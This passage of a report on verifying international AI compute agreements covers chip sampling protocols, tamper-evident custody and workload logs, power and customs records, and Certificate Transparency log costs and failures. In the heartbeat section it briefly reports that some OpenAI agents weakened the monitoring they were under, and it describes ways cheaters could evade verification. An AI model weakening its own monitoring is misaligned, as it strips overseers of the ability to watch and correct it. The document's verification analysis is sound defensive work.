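A company that picks its own sample will pick chips it can produce, while one that distrusts the inspector may suspect her of picking sites to spy on. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, offer a way around both problems with a protocol called NoCherry:

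1. The holder commits to its list of items and registers the commitment with several independent servers.
2. A public randomness beacon, a network that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds, produces the number that determines the sample. The number appears two rounds after the holder signed the commitment, when it is too late to change the list.
3. The servers sign receipts, and anyone can use them to recompute which items the holder had to reveal.

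The holder could still register several slightly different lists, each producing a different sample, and show the auditor only the most favorable one. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample covers 10%, one draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but a holder who secretly makes five draws gets at least one that misses them all 88% of the time. To prevent this, NoCherry's servers accept only one commitment under each name, and the auditor fixes the name in advance.

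Karamuk and colleagues designed the protocol for data, which a holder can reveal at once. If it were used for chips, the company would see the public draw at the same time as the inspector and could bring borrowed chips to the site while she travelled, so she should already be inside when the number appears.

### Why sampling cannot find unlisted chips

In the formula, f covers only chips on the list. Suppose a company receives 101,000 chips and sells 1,000 to a smuggler. If it listed all 101,000, about 1% are missing and 300 checks will probably expose it. If it listed only the 100,000 it kept, f is zero and

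P = 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ = 0

for every k. The inspector could check all 100,000 chips and find each one in place. Better sampling therefore gives a smuggler more reason to keep chips off the list in the first place.

Karamuk and colleagues accept that a sample of the committed items shows their quality, but not that the holder committed to everything. They point out that election auditors leave completeness to a separate compliance audit.

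The inspector can also pick chips in the hall and look them up in the registry. The same formula then gives her chance of finding an unlisted chip. This check can expose extra chips at a declared site, but it cannot lead her to an undeclared hall.

### Gaps that a log can reveal

If a data centre numbers its entries and the log receives number 18 straight after number 16, number 17 is missing. Numbering does not reveal an event if the data centre never made an entry for it. It also does not reveal that the latest entry is missing until a later one arrives.

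The recorder signs a "heartbeat" entry every minute, even if nothing has happened, so the verifier becomes suspicious when the entries stop. Cankaya points out that a cheater would have to both silence the verifier's monitor and forge its output, because otherwise the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

A heartbeat cannot show what happened after the recorder stopped. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. The log contains the same gap whether an agent, a technician or a power cut stopped the recorder.

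The verifier can still estimate how much work a gap might hide. At their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform at most about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations in 40 minutes. That is about 1/4,000 of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But in a cluster of 100,000 chips, 43 gaps of that length could hide a training run of that size. The parties should agree on how many minutes of missing records they will tolerate each month, because some recorders will fail without any tampering.

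A counter inside the chip can reveal a deleted record. Baker and colleagues outline one design in which the chip issues a signed certificate for each piece of work and permanently stores the number of certificates it has issued. If the chip reports 1,204 certificates and the operator hands over 1,203, one is missing. The verifier sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign with the count, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply. Another counter could count each time the chip ran without approved firmware.

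The verifier can also add up the chip-hours on the certificates. A cluster of 1,000 chips running for a 30-day month has 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates cover 610,000, the operator has to account for the other 110,000 as idle time, repairs or undeclared work. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined cheater because they were built for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

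All these counters depend on the chip's maker and on a verifier who knows the chip exists. They cannot help with an undeclared cluster.

### Records kept by somebody else

Inspectors looking for an undeclared cluster need records from people who had no part in hiding it. The chip totals compared earlier start with the factory's output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring that output with inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, and estimates that this could be ready in under a year. The verifier would still have to trust the factory inspectors and would need access to every factory that makes such chips.

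US exporters submit an electronic customs filing with shipment details before the goods leave, and IAPS suggests comparing the licence with carrier tracking data, air waybills and warehouse receipts. The exporter supplies the customs filing, so a match between the filing and the log may show only that the exporter gave the same false information in both. Tracking data is more useful because it comes from the carrier and is harder for the exporter to control. IAPS expects document checks to work only against cheats of low or moderate sophistication.

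Electricity use is harder to hide than paperwork. Parshall considers a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. An evader could spread a training run across hundreds of such clusters.

The utility can look for hidden loads by comparing the power that enters a branch of the grid with the total on its customers' meters. The two should match apart from small losses, so a larger gap suggests a hidden load. BC Hydro, the electricity company in British Columbia, used this method with about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to the 16-chip cluster.

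An evader who pays for the electricity leaves no such remainder, so the utility has to recognise the pattern of use instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) doubts that this works for smaller data centres, because hospitals, hotels and cold stores also run around the clock. Parshall's figures suggest that few buildings use power as steadily as AI chips. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak. In a national model of about 492,000 such buildings, fewer than ten did. The measured sample was not representative, but even if its rate held nationally, there would be fewer than 4,000 buildings to visit.

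The harder case is a cluster behind the meter of a much larger business. Parshall assumes that the host would need to use at least five times as much power as the cluster. The utility could not identify such a cluster directly, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many scenarios this would take roughly as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, about 30,000 a year.

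The evader could also generate its own power, a possibility Parshall does not mention. And if the state itself is cheating, the utility may be working for it. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore treats power records as a complement to satellites and aircraft.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres. That is plausible for large buildings (Parshall puts the threshold at about 10 megawatts), but an evader may put the chips somewhere else. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site on the seabed could train a model with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be much harder to find once it was running, so inspectors would have the best chance of catching it during construction, by watching the few companies that make suitable pressure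 vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

### Where logs fit in a verification system

Two 2025 reports on verifying AI agreements help show how much of this a log can do. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four goals, which the table applies to custody logs.

| What the verifier wants to establish | What a log contributes | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as declared | A dated commitment made before the verifier asks | Repeating parts of the work |
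| Declared work followed the rules | The exact version of the model or data to test | Safety tests and checks of the data |
| Known clusters did no undeclared work | Heartbeats, certificate counts and chip-hour totals | Network taps, power sensors and inspections |
| Nobody has a hidden cluster | The last known holder of each missing chip | Factory audits, power records, informants and intelligence |

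A log helps most with the first goal and least with the last. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheater will cheat where detection is least likely. If a treaty had a 95% chance of catching cheating on each of the first three goals but only 20% on the fourth, its overall chance of catching a cheater would be close to 20%. Once an adequate log exists, additional money would probably do more good if spent on finding hidden clusters than on improving the log.

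Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could each cover all four goals. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think that without substantial further research, the technical layers would be too easy to evade, but that the other three could start with little preparation.

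A whistleblower can report a forged invoice or a data centre in a mine without using the log. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater could rely on a small, closely watched team, and that automation may reduce the number of people involved. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

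The other report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes from a group led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It separates methods a state can use alone, such as satellites and spying, from those that need the other side's cooperation. A custody log is a cooperative method, so it provides the most evidence about states that agree to take part and the least about what they choose to leave out.

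Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme requires special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. To be cautious, they also assume that developers will learn to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a complete record would have to cover many more sites.

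### The dispute over false records

People disagree about whether a log is worth having if its entries may be false. Critics say a lie carries more authority in such a log than in a spreadsheet. An official with 200 cases to clear may see the word "verified" beside a forged invoice and not ask what was verified. A government might even dismiss some of its inspectors because it has a log.

Defenders reply that a log forces a liar to choose one story before learning what other evidence exists. Without a log, an exporter questioned in November about a sale in March could find out what prosecutors already know and write an invoice to fit. If the exporter had logged a false invoice in March naming a customer in Malaysia, they couldn't change it undetected. The carrier's records or a former employee may contradict the invoice years later, and the false entry helps to show that the exporter intended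 to deceive.

The chance of such a contradiction grows with time. If new evidence has a 10% chance of surfacing each year, it has a 65% chance of surfacing within ten years. Cankaya argues that a cheater is deterred when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. Late discovery can deter a company whose managers fear prison, but it will do less to deter a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage within two years.

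The defenders seem right that the evidence is valuable, and the critics seem right about how people will read it. A registry could reduce the risk of misreading by showing what supports each entry next to its proof, such as "declared by the seller only" or "chip tested by two inspectors on 9 May". The forged invoice would then carry the weaker label, even if many witnesses had signed the checkpoint covering it.

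## What a log costs to run and how logs fail in service

A forged invoice can be detected ten years after the sale only if someone has kept the log running that whole time. Certificate Transparency provides the best evidence of what this costs and what goes wrong, because its log operators discuss failures openly.

### From nearly a million dollars a year to ten thousand

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began running logs of the original design in 2019. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas) put their cloud costs at "approaching seven figures" a year. The logs stored their entries in relational databases, in six-month shards of 7 to 10 terabytes each. People who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded its database. When Let's Encrypt limited their download speed, they took longer to find false certificates. Let's Encrypt stopped adding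 entries to these logs at the end of November 2025. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that the last of them would shut down after the end of February 2026.

According to Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Geomys runs a log of a newer design for $10,000 a year, including hardware, rack space and bandwidth. Valsorda created the design with help from Let's Encrypt and others. The new design differs from the old one in three ways.

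The log consists of files called tiles, each holding 256 hashes or 256 entries. A full tile never changes. A tile of hashes is 8 kilobytes, and in a log of two billion entries a client can compute any inclusion proof from at most seven of them. In the old design, the server had to look up and compute a separate answer for each certificate.

The tiles are ordinary files, so they can be stored on a plain disk or in object storage, which cloud companies rent much more cheaply than databases. Many clients request the same tiles, so web caches can deliver them. The Geomys log took up 314 gibibytes in June 2026 and sent 400 to 800 megabits per second, while operators of older logs reported one to two gigabits per second. However, McPherrin (2025), in *Let's Encrypt Static Logs reset*, reported that object storage slowed down when a large share of new certificates moved to a new storage area.

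The new logs also have no merge delay. An old log replied to each submission immediately with a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. The new logs collect submissions into batches and reply only after adding the batch to the tree. Submitters wait slightly longer for a reply, but the operator can no longer miss a deadline for adding a certificate.

In *Static Certificate Transparency*, the search service MerkleMap disputes the old figure. It calculates that 20 terabytes of Amazon's database storage costs $27,600 a year at list price and that the whole database should cost at most $200,000. It suspects that bandwidth charges explain the rest. It also objects that Amazon, a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt, sells the object storage that the new design favours. MerkleMap says its own database holds more than 18 billion certificates and costs far less.

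The objection has some merit because Let's Encrypt has not published a breakdown. But Aas blamed the database as a whole, including large servers with fast disks and plenty of memory, not just the storage. MerkleMap also estimates that the old design's database could run on dedicated hardware costing less than $20,000 a year, which is close to what Geomys pays. Much of the saving may come from leaving the cloud rather than from the tiles. This hardly matters for a chip registry, since both sides agree that a large log can run cheaply.

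MerkleMap's other complaint, which matters more to a chip buyer, is that a client cannot find an entry in a tiled log from the entry's hash alone and has to know its position. The new logs include the position in the signed reply, so the buyer should keep that reply.

### How large a custody log would be

Suppose a registry covers ten million chips, and each chip has five entries of 500 bytes:

10,000,000 × 5 × 500 bytes = 25 GB.

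The hashes of the entries add 1.6 GB. Even at the database price MerkleMap quotes, storing the entries would cost about $35 a year. The assumed 500 bytes per entry leaves room for two of the small signatures now in common use. Two quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signatures would add nearly 5 kilobytes to each entry and bring the total to roughly 260 GB.

Workload logs are much larger. If a data centre records a million hashes per second, it produces

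1,000,000 × 32 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.8 TB a day,

or about a petabyte a year. A busy site could produce far more, as in Cankaya and colleagues' upper estimate of 200 petabytes a year.

The data centre can avoid sending all this to the verifier by building a Merkle tree over the hashes and publishing one 32-byte root per second. The verifier then receives under 3 MB a day. Seven quantum-resistant witness signatures on every root would add about 1.5 GB a day, or 24 MB if the witnesses signed only once a minute.

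Computing the hashes is the easy part of running a log. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) describes a Python program that added more than 130,000 entries per second to a Merkle tree on one workstation, using less than 5 MB of memory. At that rate, eight workstations could handle the million hashes per second.

The table suggests who could store what. An agreement would have to set the actual periods.

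| Party | What it stores | How much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry operator | Every chip entry and the tree | About 27 GB | As long as the registry exists |
| Chip makers and holders | The salts, contracts and delivery papers behind their entries | Varies | Until ten years after the chip's destruction |
| Data centre | Workload hashes and the data needed to explain them | 2.8 TB of hashes a day, plus the data | One year |
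| Verifier | The roots of both logs | About 1 GB a year | Permanently |
| Witness | The latest checkpoint of each log | A few kilobytes | Until it signs the next one |
| Monitor | A full copy of the chip registry | About 27 GB | As long as it monitors |

Certificate logs can discard old data. Valsorda's storage estimate assumes that the operator deletes each six-month shard a month after its certificates expire. A chip registry can't do this, because a chip made in 2026 may change hands in 2032.

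### What the servers' price leaves out

Browsers require a certificate log to be available 99% of the time over three months, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime. Valsorda thinks one person working office hours can probably meet this requirement, because certificate authorities switch to another log when a log is down. A chip registry would need people on call if warehouses had to wait for its reply before releasing a crate.

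Certificate Transparency also depends on organisations willing to run logs for everyone else. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, counted only five organisations running the logs that record most of the world's certificates. The budget below for a chip registry uses round, assumed amounts, meant only for comparing the items.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and bandwidth | Three sites at Geomys's price | $30,000 |
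| Staff | Six people at $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Key custody | Signing devices at two sites, with an annual audit | $100,000 |
| Monitors | Two independent teams at $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Inspections | 100 visits at $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Integration with suppliers | 200 companies at $50,000, spread over five years | $2,000,000 |

The total is $5.73 million, or 57 cents per chip, and the servers account for about half of 1%. Even if the other figures were several times too high, better log software would save almost nothing. Integration may be the hardest cost to predict, because a large manufacturer can connect its stock system to the registry while a small reseller may keep its stock in a spreadsheet. Hourly anchoring in a public blockchain would add less than the servers cost, at the $1 fee assumed earlier.

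### How long a lasting record takes

Anyone who acts on a log entry needs to know whether it would survive a power cut, because computers often hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. Beshane measured how waiting for the disk affects performance, using the prototype that logs decisions about requests to an AI system. The main test used four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

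| When the program replies | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the decision, with no record | 0.00094 ms | 1.7 million |
| After signing a record that may still be in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the disk confirms the record | 16.0 ms | About 242 |

Adding workers did not increase the number of requests per second, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Each write to disk took about 4 milliseconds, so the median wait rose from 4 milliseconds with one worker to 16 with four and 32 with eight. Beshane tested a single computer and did not include network delays.

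Each receipt shows whether the disk had confirmed the record. A buyer should insist on a receipt with that confirmation, since a 16-millisecond delay makes no difference to a chip sale. A data centre logging a million hashes per second would need more than 4,000 times the speed Beshane measured, so it would have to write them in batches. If it wrote a batch every second, a crash could destroy about a second's worth of hashes.

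### Twenty-three failures

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Six logs never added entries they had promised to add, five added entries late, and five were down for days. Four logs had conflicting signed roots. The other three cases were lost data, an entry that did not match its hash, and a compromised signing key.

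Ayer attributes none of the listed failures to a dishonest operator. The most common causes were promising to add entries before adding them and storing the log in a database. Ayer estimates that operators could have avoided between 12 and 18 of the failures by replying only after storing a signed root, keeping their data in tiles, and using software that catches configuration mistakes. Verifiers still have to take every failure seriously because an accident can leave the same traces as fraud.

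Size limits are the most predictable problem. Let's Encrypt lost a test log when its MySQL database reached a limit of 16 TiB. An operator can avoid this by starting a new shard in time, and would notice the failure at once because the database refuses new entries. A chip registry of 25 GB would stay far below the limit, but a workload log that grew by 2.8 TB a day would reach it in less than a week.

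A log's database can also fail beyond repair. In September 2022, Rowley (2022) described a database at the certificate authority DigiCert as "totally dead" in *Yeti CT log database issue*, with too many records to recover. The next day, DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that Chrome would retire two DigiCert logs in mid-October.

Missed merge deadlines are harder to notice, because someone has to check that the operator kept its promise. *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (Edgecombe, 2017) reports one such case. Edgecombe had a signed promise to add a certificate to a log run by the certificate authority WoSign, but the log returned an error when he asked for an inclusion proof. His complete copy of the log had no matching entry either. His program found valid proofs for the same certificate in two other logs.

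In Ayer's count, every log that never added its missing entries was retired, but none that only added them late was. A chip buyer's software could request an inclusion proof the day after each purchase. If the entry never appeared, the buyer could submit it to a replacement log, along with the first log's broken promise to include it.

### The flipped bit that ended a log

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. It didn't match the root DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the mismatch to the hash of entry 65,562,066. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found a version that fitted the tree. A single bit had changed before DigiCert signed the root, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

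DigiCert could not repair the log. It could not feasibly find a different entry that matched the wrong hash, and correcting the hash would have meant signing a second root for a log size it had already signed.

Chrome retired the log three weeks later. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Existing certificates kept working because each also carried a promise from at least one other log. Certificate authorities had to send new certificates to other logs.

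A chip registry with only one log would have no others to fall back on. It could have two machines build the tree separately and sign a root only when their results match, which would catch a flipped bit while it can still be corrected. Valsorda also tells operators to use error-correcting memory.

Damage to a stored entry is less serious if its hash in the tree is correct, because anyone with a good copy can supply the correct data. In March 2022, Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and recovered the data from a copy that Google kept, according to *Oak 2022* (2022).

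### Why restoring a backup can break the log

On 28 February 2017, an outage at Amazon's storage service affected a certificate log run by the security company Venafi. Venafi later gave this sequence of events, in Greenwich Mean Time:

```
17:36  last successful backup
17:38  backups start to fail, but the log keeps growing
18:42  server publishes a signed root for 90,167 entries
18:55  Amazon's software automatically shuts the server down
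22:22  server restored from the old backup signs a root for 90,161 entries
22:25  Venafi notices and stops the server
```

Venafi restored its log from a backup that lacked the latest entries, and a different entry then took the place of one of them. Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that the log could not produce a valid consistency proof between two of its roots, and that he had seen two different certificates at the same position. Venafi restored the correct data within ten minutes, but nine monitors had already received the wrong root.

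The incident started an argument about whether a log should be removed for an honest mistake. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency standard, thought Venafi could continue if it showed that the log now contained every certificate it had accepted. Ayer replied that any monitor with the wrong root would keep reporting an error, and that an operator cannot retract a signed root. Chrome removed the log. According to *Upcoming Log Removal* (2017), the removal affected only certificates logged after 18:42, when the server published its last good root.

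Ayer's rule seems right for a chip registry too. If bad restores were excused, an operator who wanted to hide a sale could restore a backup from the day before and call it an accident.

Valsorda calls backups "useless" for a certificate log because restoring one returns the log to an earlier state. The operator should instead copy each entry to several disks before signing a root that covers it. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* also describes keeping the log's latest checkpoint in one place, where a server can replace it only if it hasn't changed since that server last read it. This prevents two servers from extending the log in different directions.

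Witnesses would have limited the damage at Venafi by refusing to sign the root for 90,161 entries. People can still use an old backup to read old entries, as long as nobody uses it to sign new roots.

### Stolen and lost keys

In May 2020, attackers broke into the servers behind DigiCert's log CT2 through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing many computers. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the attackers could have requested the log's signing key. DigiCert thought they hadn't but could not prove it, so it assumed they had the key. It noticed the break-in because the attackers were running their own programs on its machines, and a more careful attacker would have been much harder to notice.

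A thief with the log's signing key can sign a promise for an entry that is not in the log, or a checkpoint for a different version of the log. A client would discover the false promise by asking for an inclusion proof. Witnesses make a false checkpoint much less useful, because the thief also needs their signatures.

Rowley proposed distrusting everything after the last good checkpoint, since no root signed before the break-in covered the later promises. Chrome retired the log, as it does after accidental failures. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome cannot tell accidental misbehaviour from intentional.

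A log's signing key can cause failures even when nobody steals it. Ristić (2023) reports in *Sabre CT Log Issued Invalid SCTs* that a log used a misconfigured key for almost a day after an upgrade and signed promises that failed verification. Its operator could have caught this by checking each signature before sending it. If an operator loses its only key, it can't sign another checkpoint, although proofs against the old checkpoints still work. A spare key at a second site prevents this but creates another copy that could be stolen. Both copies should be in devices that sign without releasing the key, and changes to them should require two people.

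A chip registry could use the same procedure to replace a log after any of these failures:

1. The operator stops accepting entries, and the witnesses agree on the last good checkpoint.
2. The operator starts a new log with a new key. The first entry contains the old log's last good root and size, and the reason it ended.
3. Submitters send again any entry that the old root does not cover.
4. The operator and the monitors keep the old log readable, so that its proofs still work.

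### Keeping old records believable

A log entry made in 2027 may be needed as evidence in court in 2050, and its signatures will probably weaken before its hashes do. A large quantum computer could use the public key to calculate the secret key for most signatures in use today. Known quantum attacks on hash functions only speed up the search for a match, which should leave SHA-256 with a wide safety margin.

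Someone who built such a computer in 2035 could sign a false checkpoint and date it 2027. A regulator who had saved the genuine root could still check old proofs, because those use only hashes. But a newcomer shown two checkpoints dated 2027 could not tell which was genuine.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta's renewal method keeps an old checkpoint verifiable after its signature method is broken, provided the operator renews it before then. For example, in 2034 the operator could put the old checkpoint, its signatures and the matching public keys into a new entry, and sign the new root with a stronger method. A forger in 2035 could still make a false checkpoint dated 2027, but couldn't place it under the 2034 root. The one new entry protects everything under the old root, including the buyers' and sellers' signatures if the entries contain them.

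Replacing the hash function takes more work. A new hash of the old root would still depend on all the old hashes beneath it, so the operator must rehash every entry before the old function fails. Rehashing a 25 GB registry at 500 megabytes per second takes 50 seconds. For a workload log, the data centre would have to rehash the data that the logged hashes were computed from. If it keeps that data for only a year, it may be easier to switch functions early and let the old records expire.

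In the first week of December 2026, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to its quantum-resistant standards. Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature recommended for witnesses, but does not break it in practice. NIST assessed the results and said it remained confident in the standards.

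The US National Security Agency (NSA) called for national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption, Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA and two other US bodies said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advised urgent action. Its technology chief said a separate discovery affected algorithms now in use but would not name the algorithms, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

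A new registry should therefore use quantum-resistant signatures from the start and be able to replace them. It could also sign its most important checkpoints with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. These signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, which is manageable once an hour. Since outsiders don't know which algorithms the undisclosed discovery affects, re-stamping every year seems sensible and costs almost nothing.

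The signing keys inside AI chips are a harder problem, because no software update can fix a chip whose hardware allows only an older kind of signature. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Replies that the chip signed before the signature method failed would remain good evidence if the registry had re-stamped them. After the failure, a dummy board could forge new replies, so inspectors would have to examine the chip itself.
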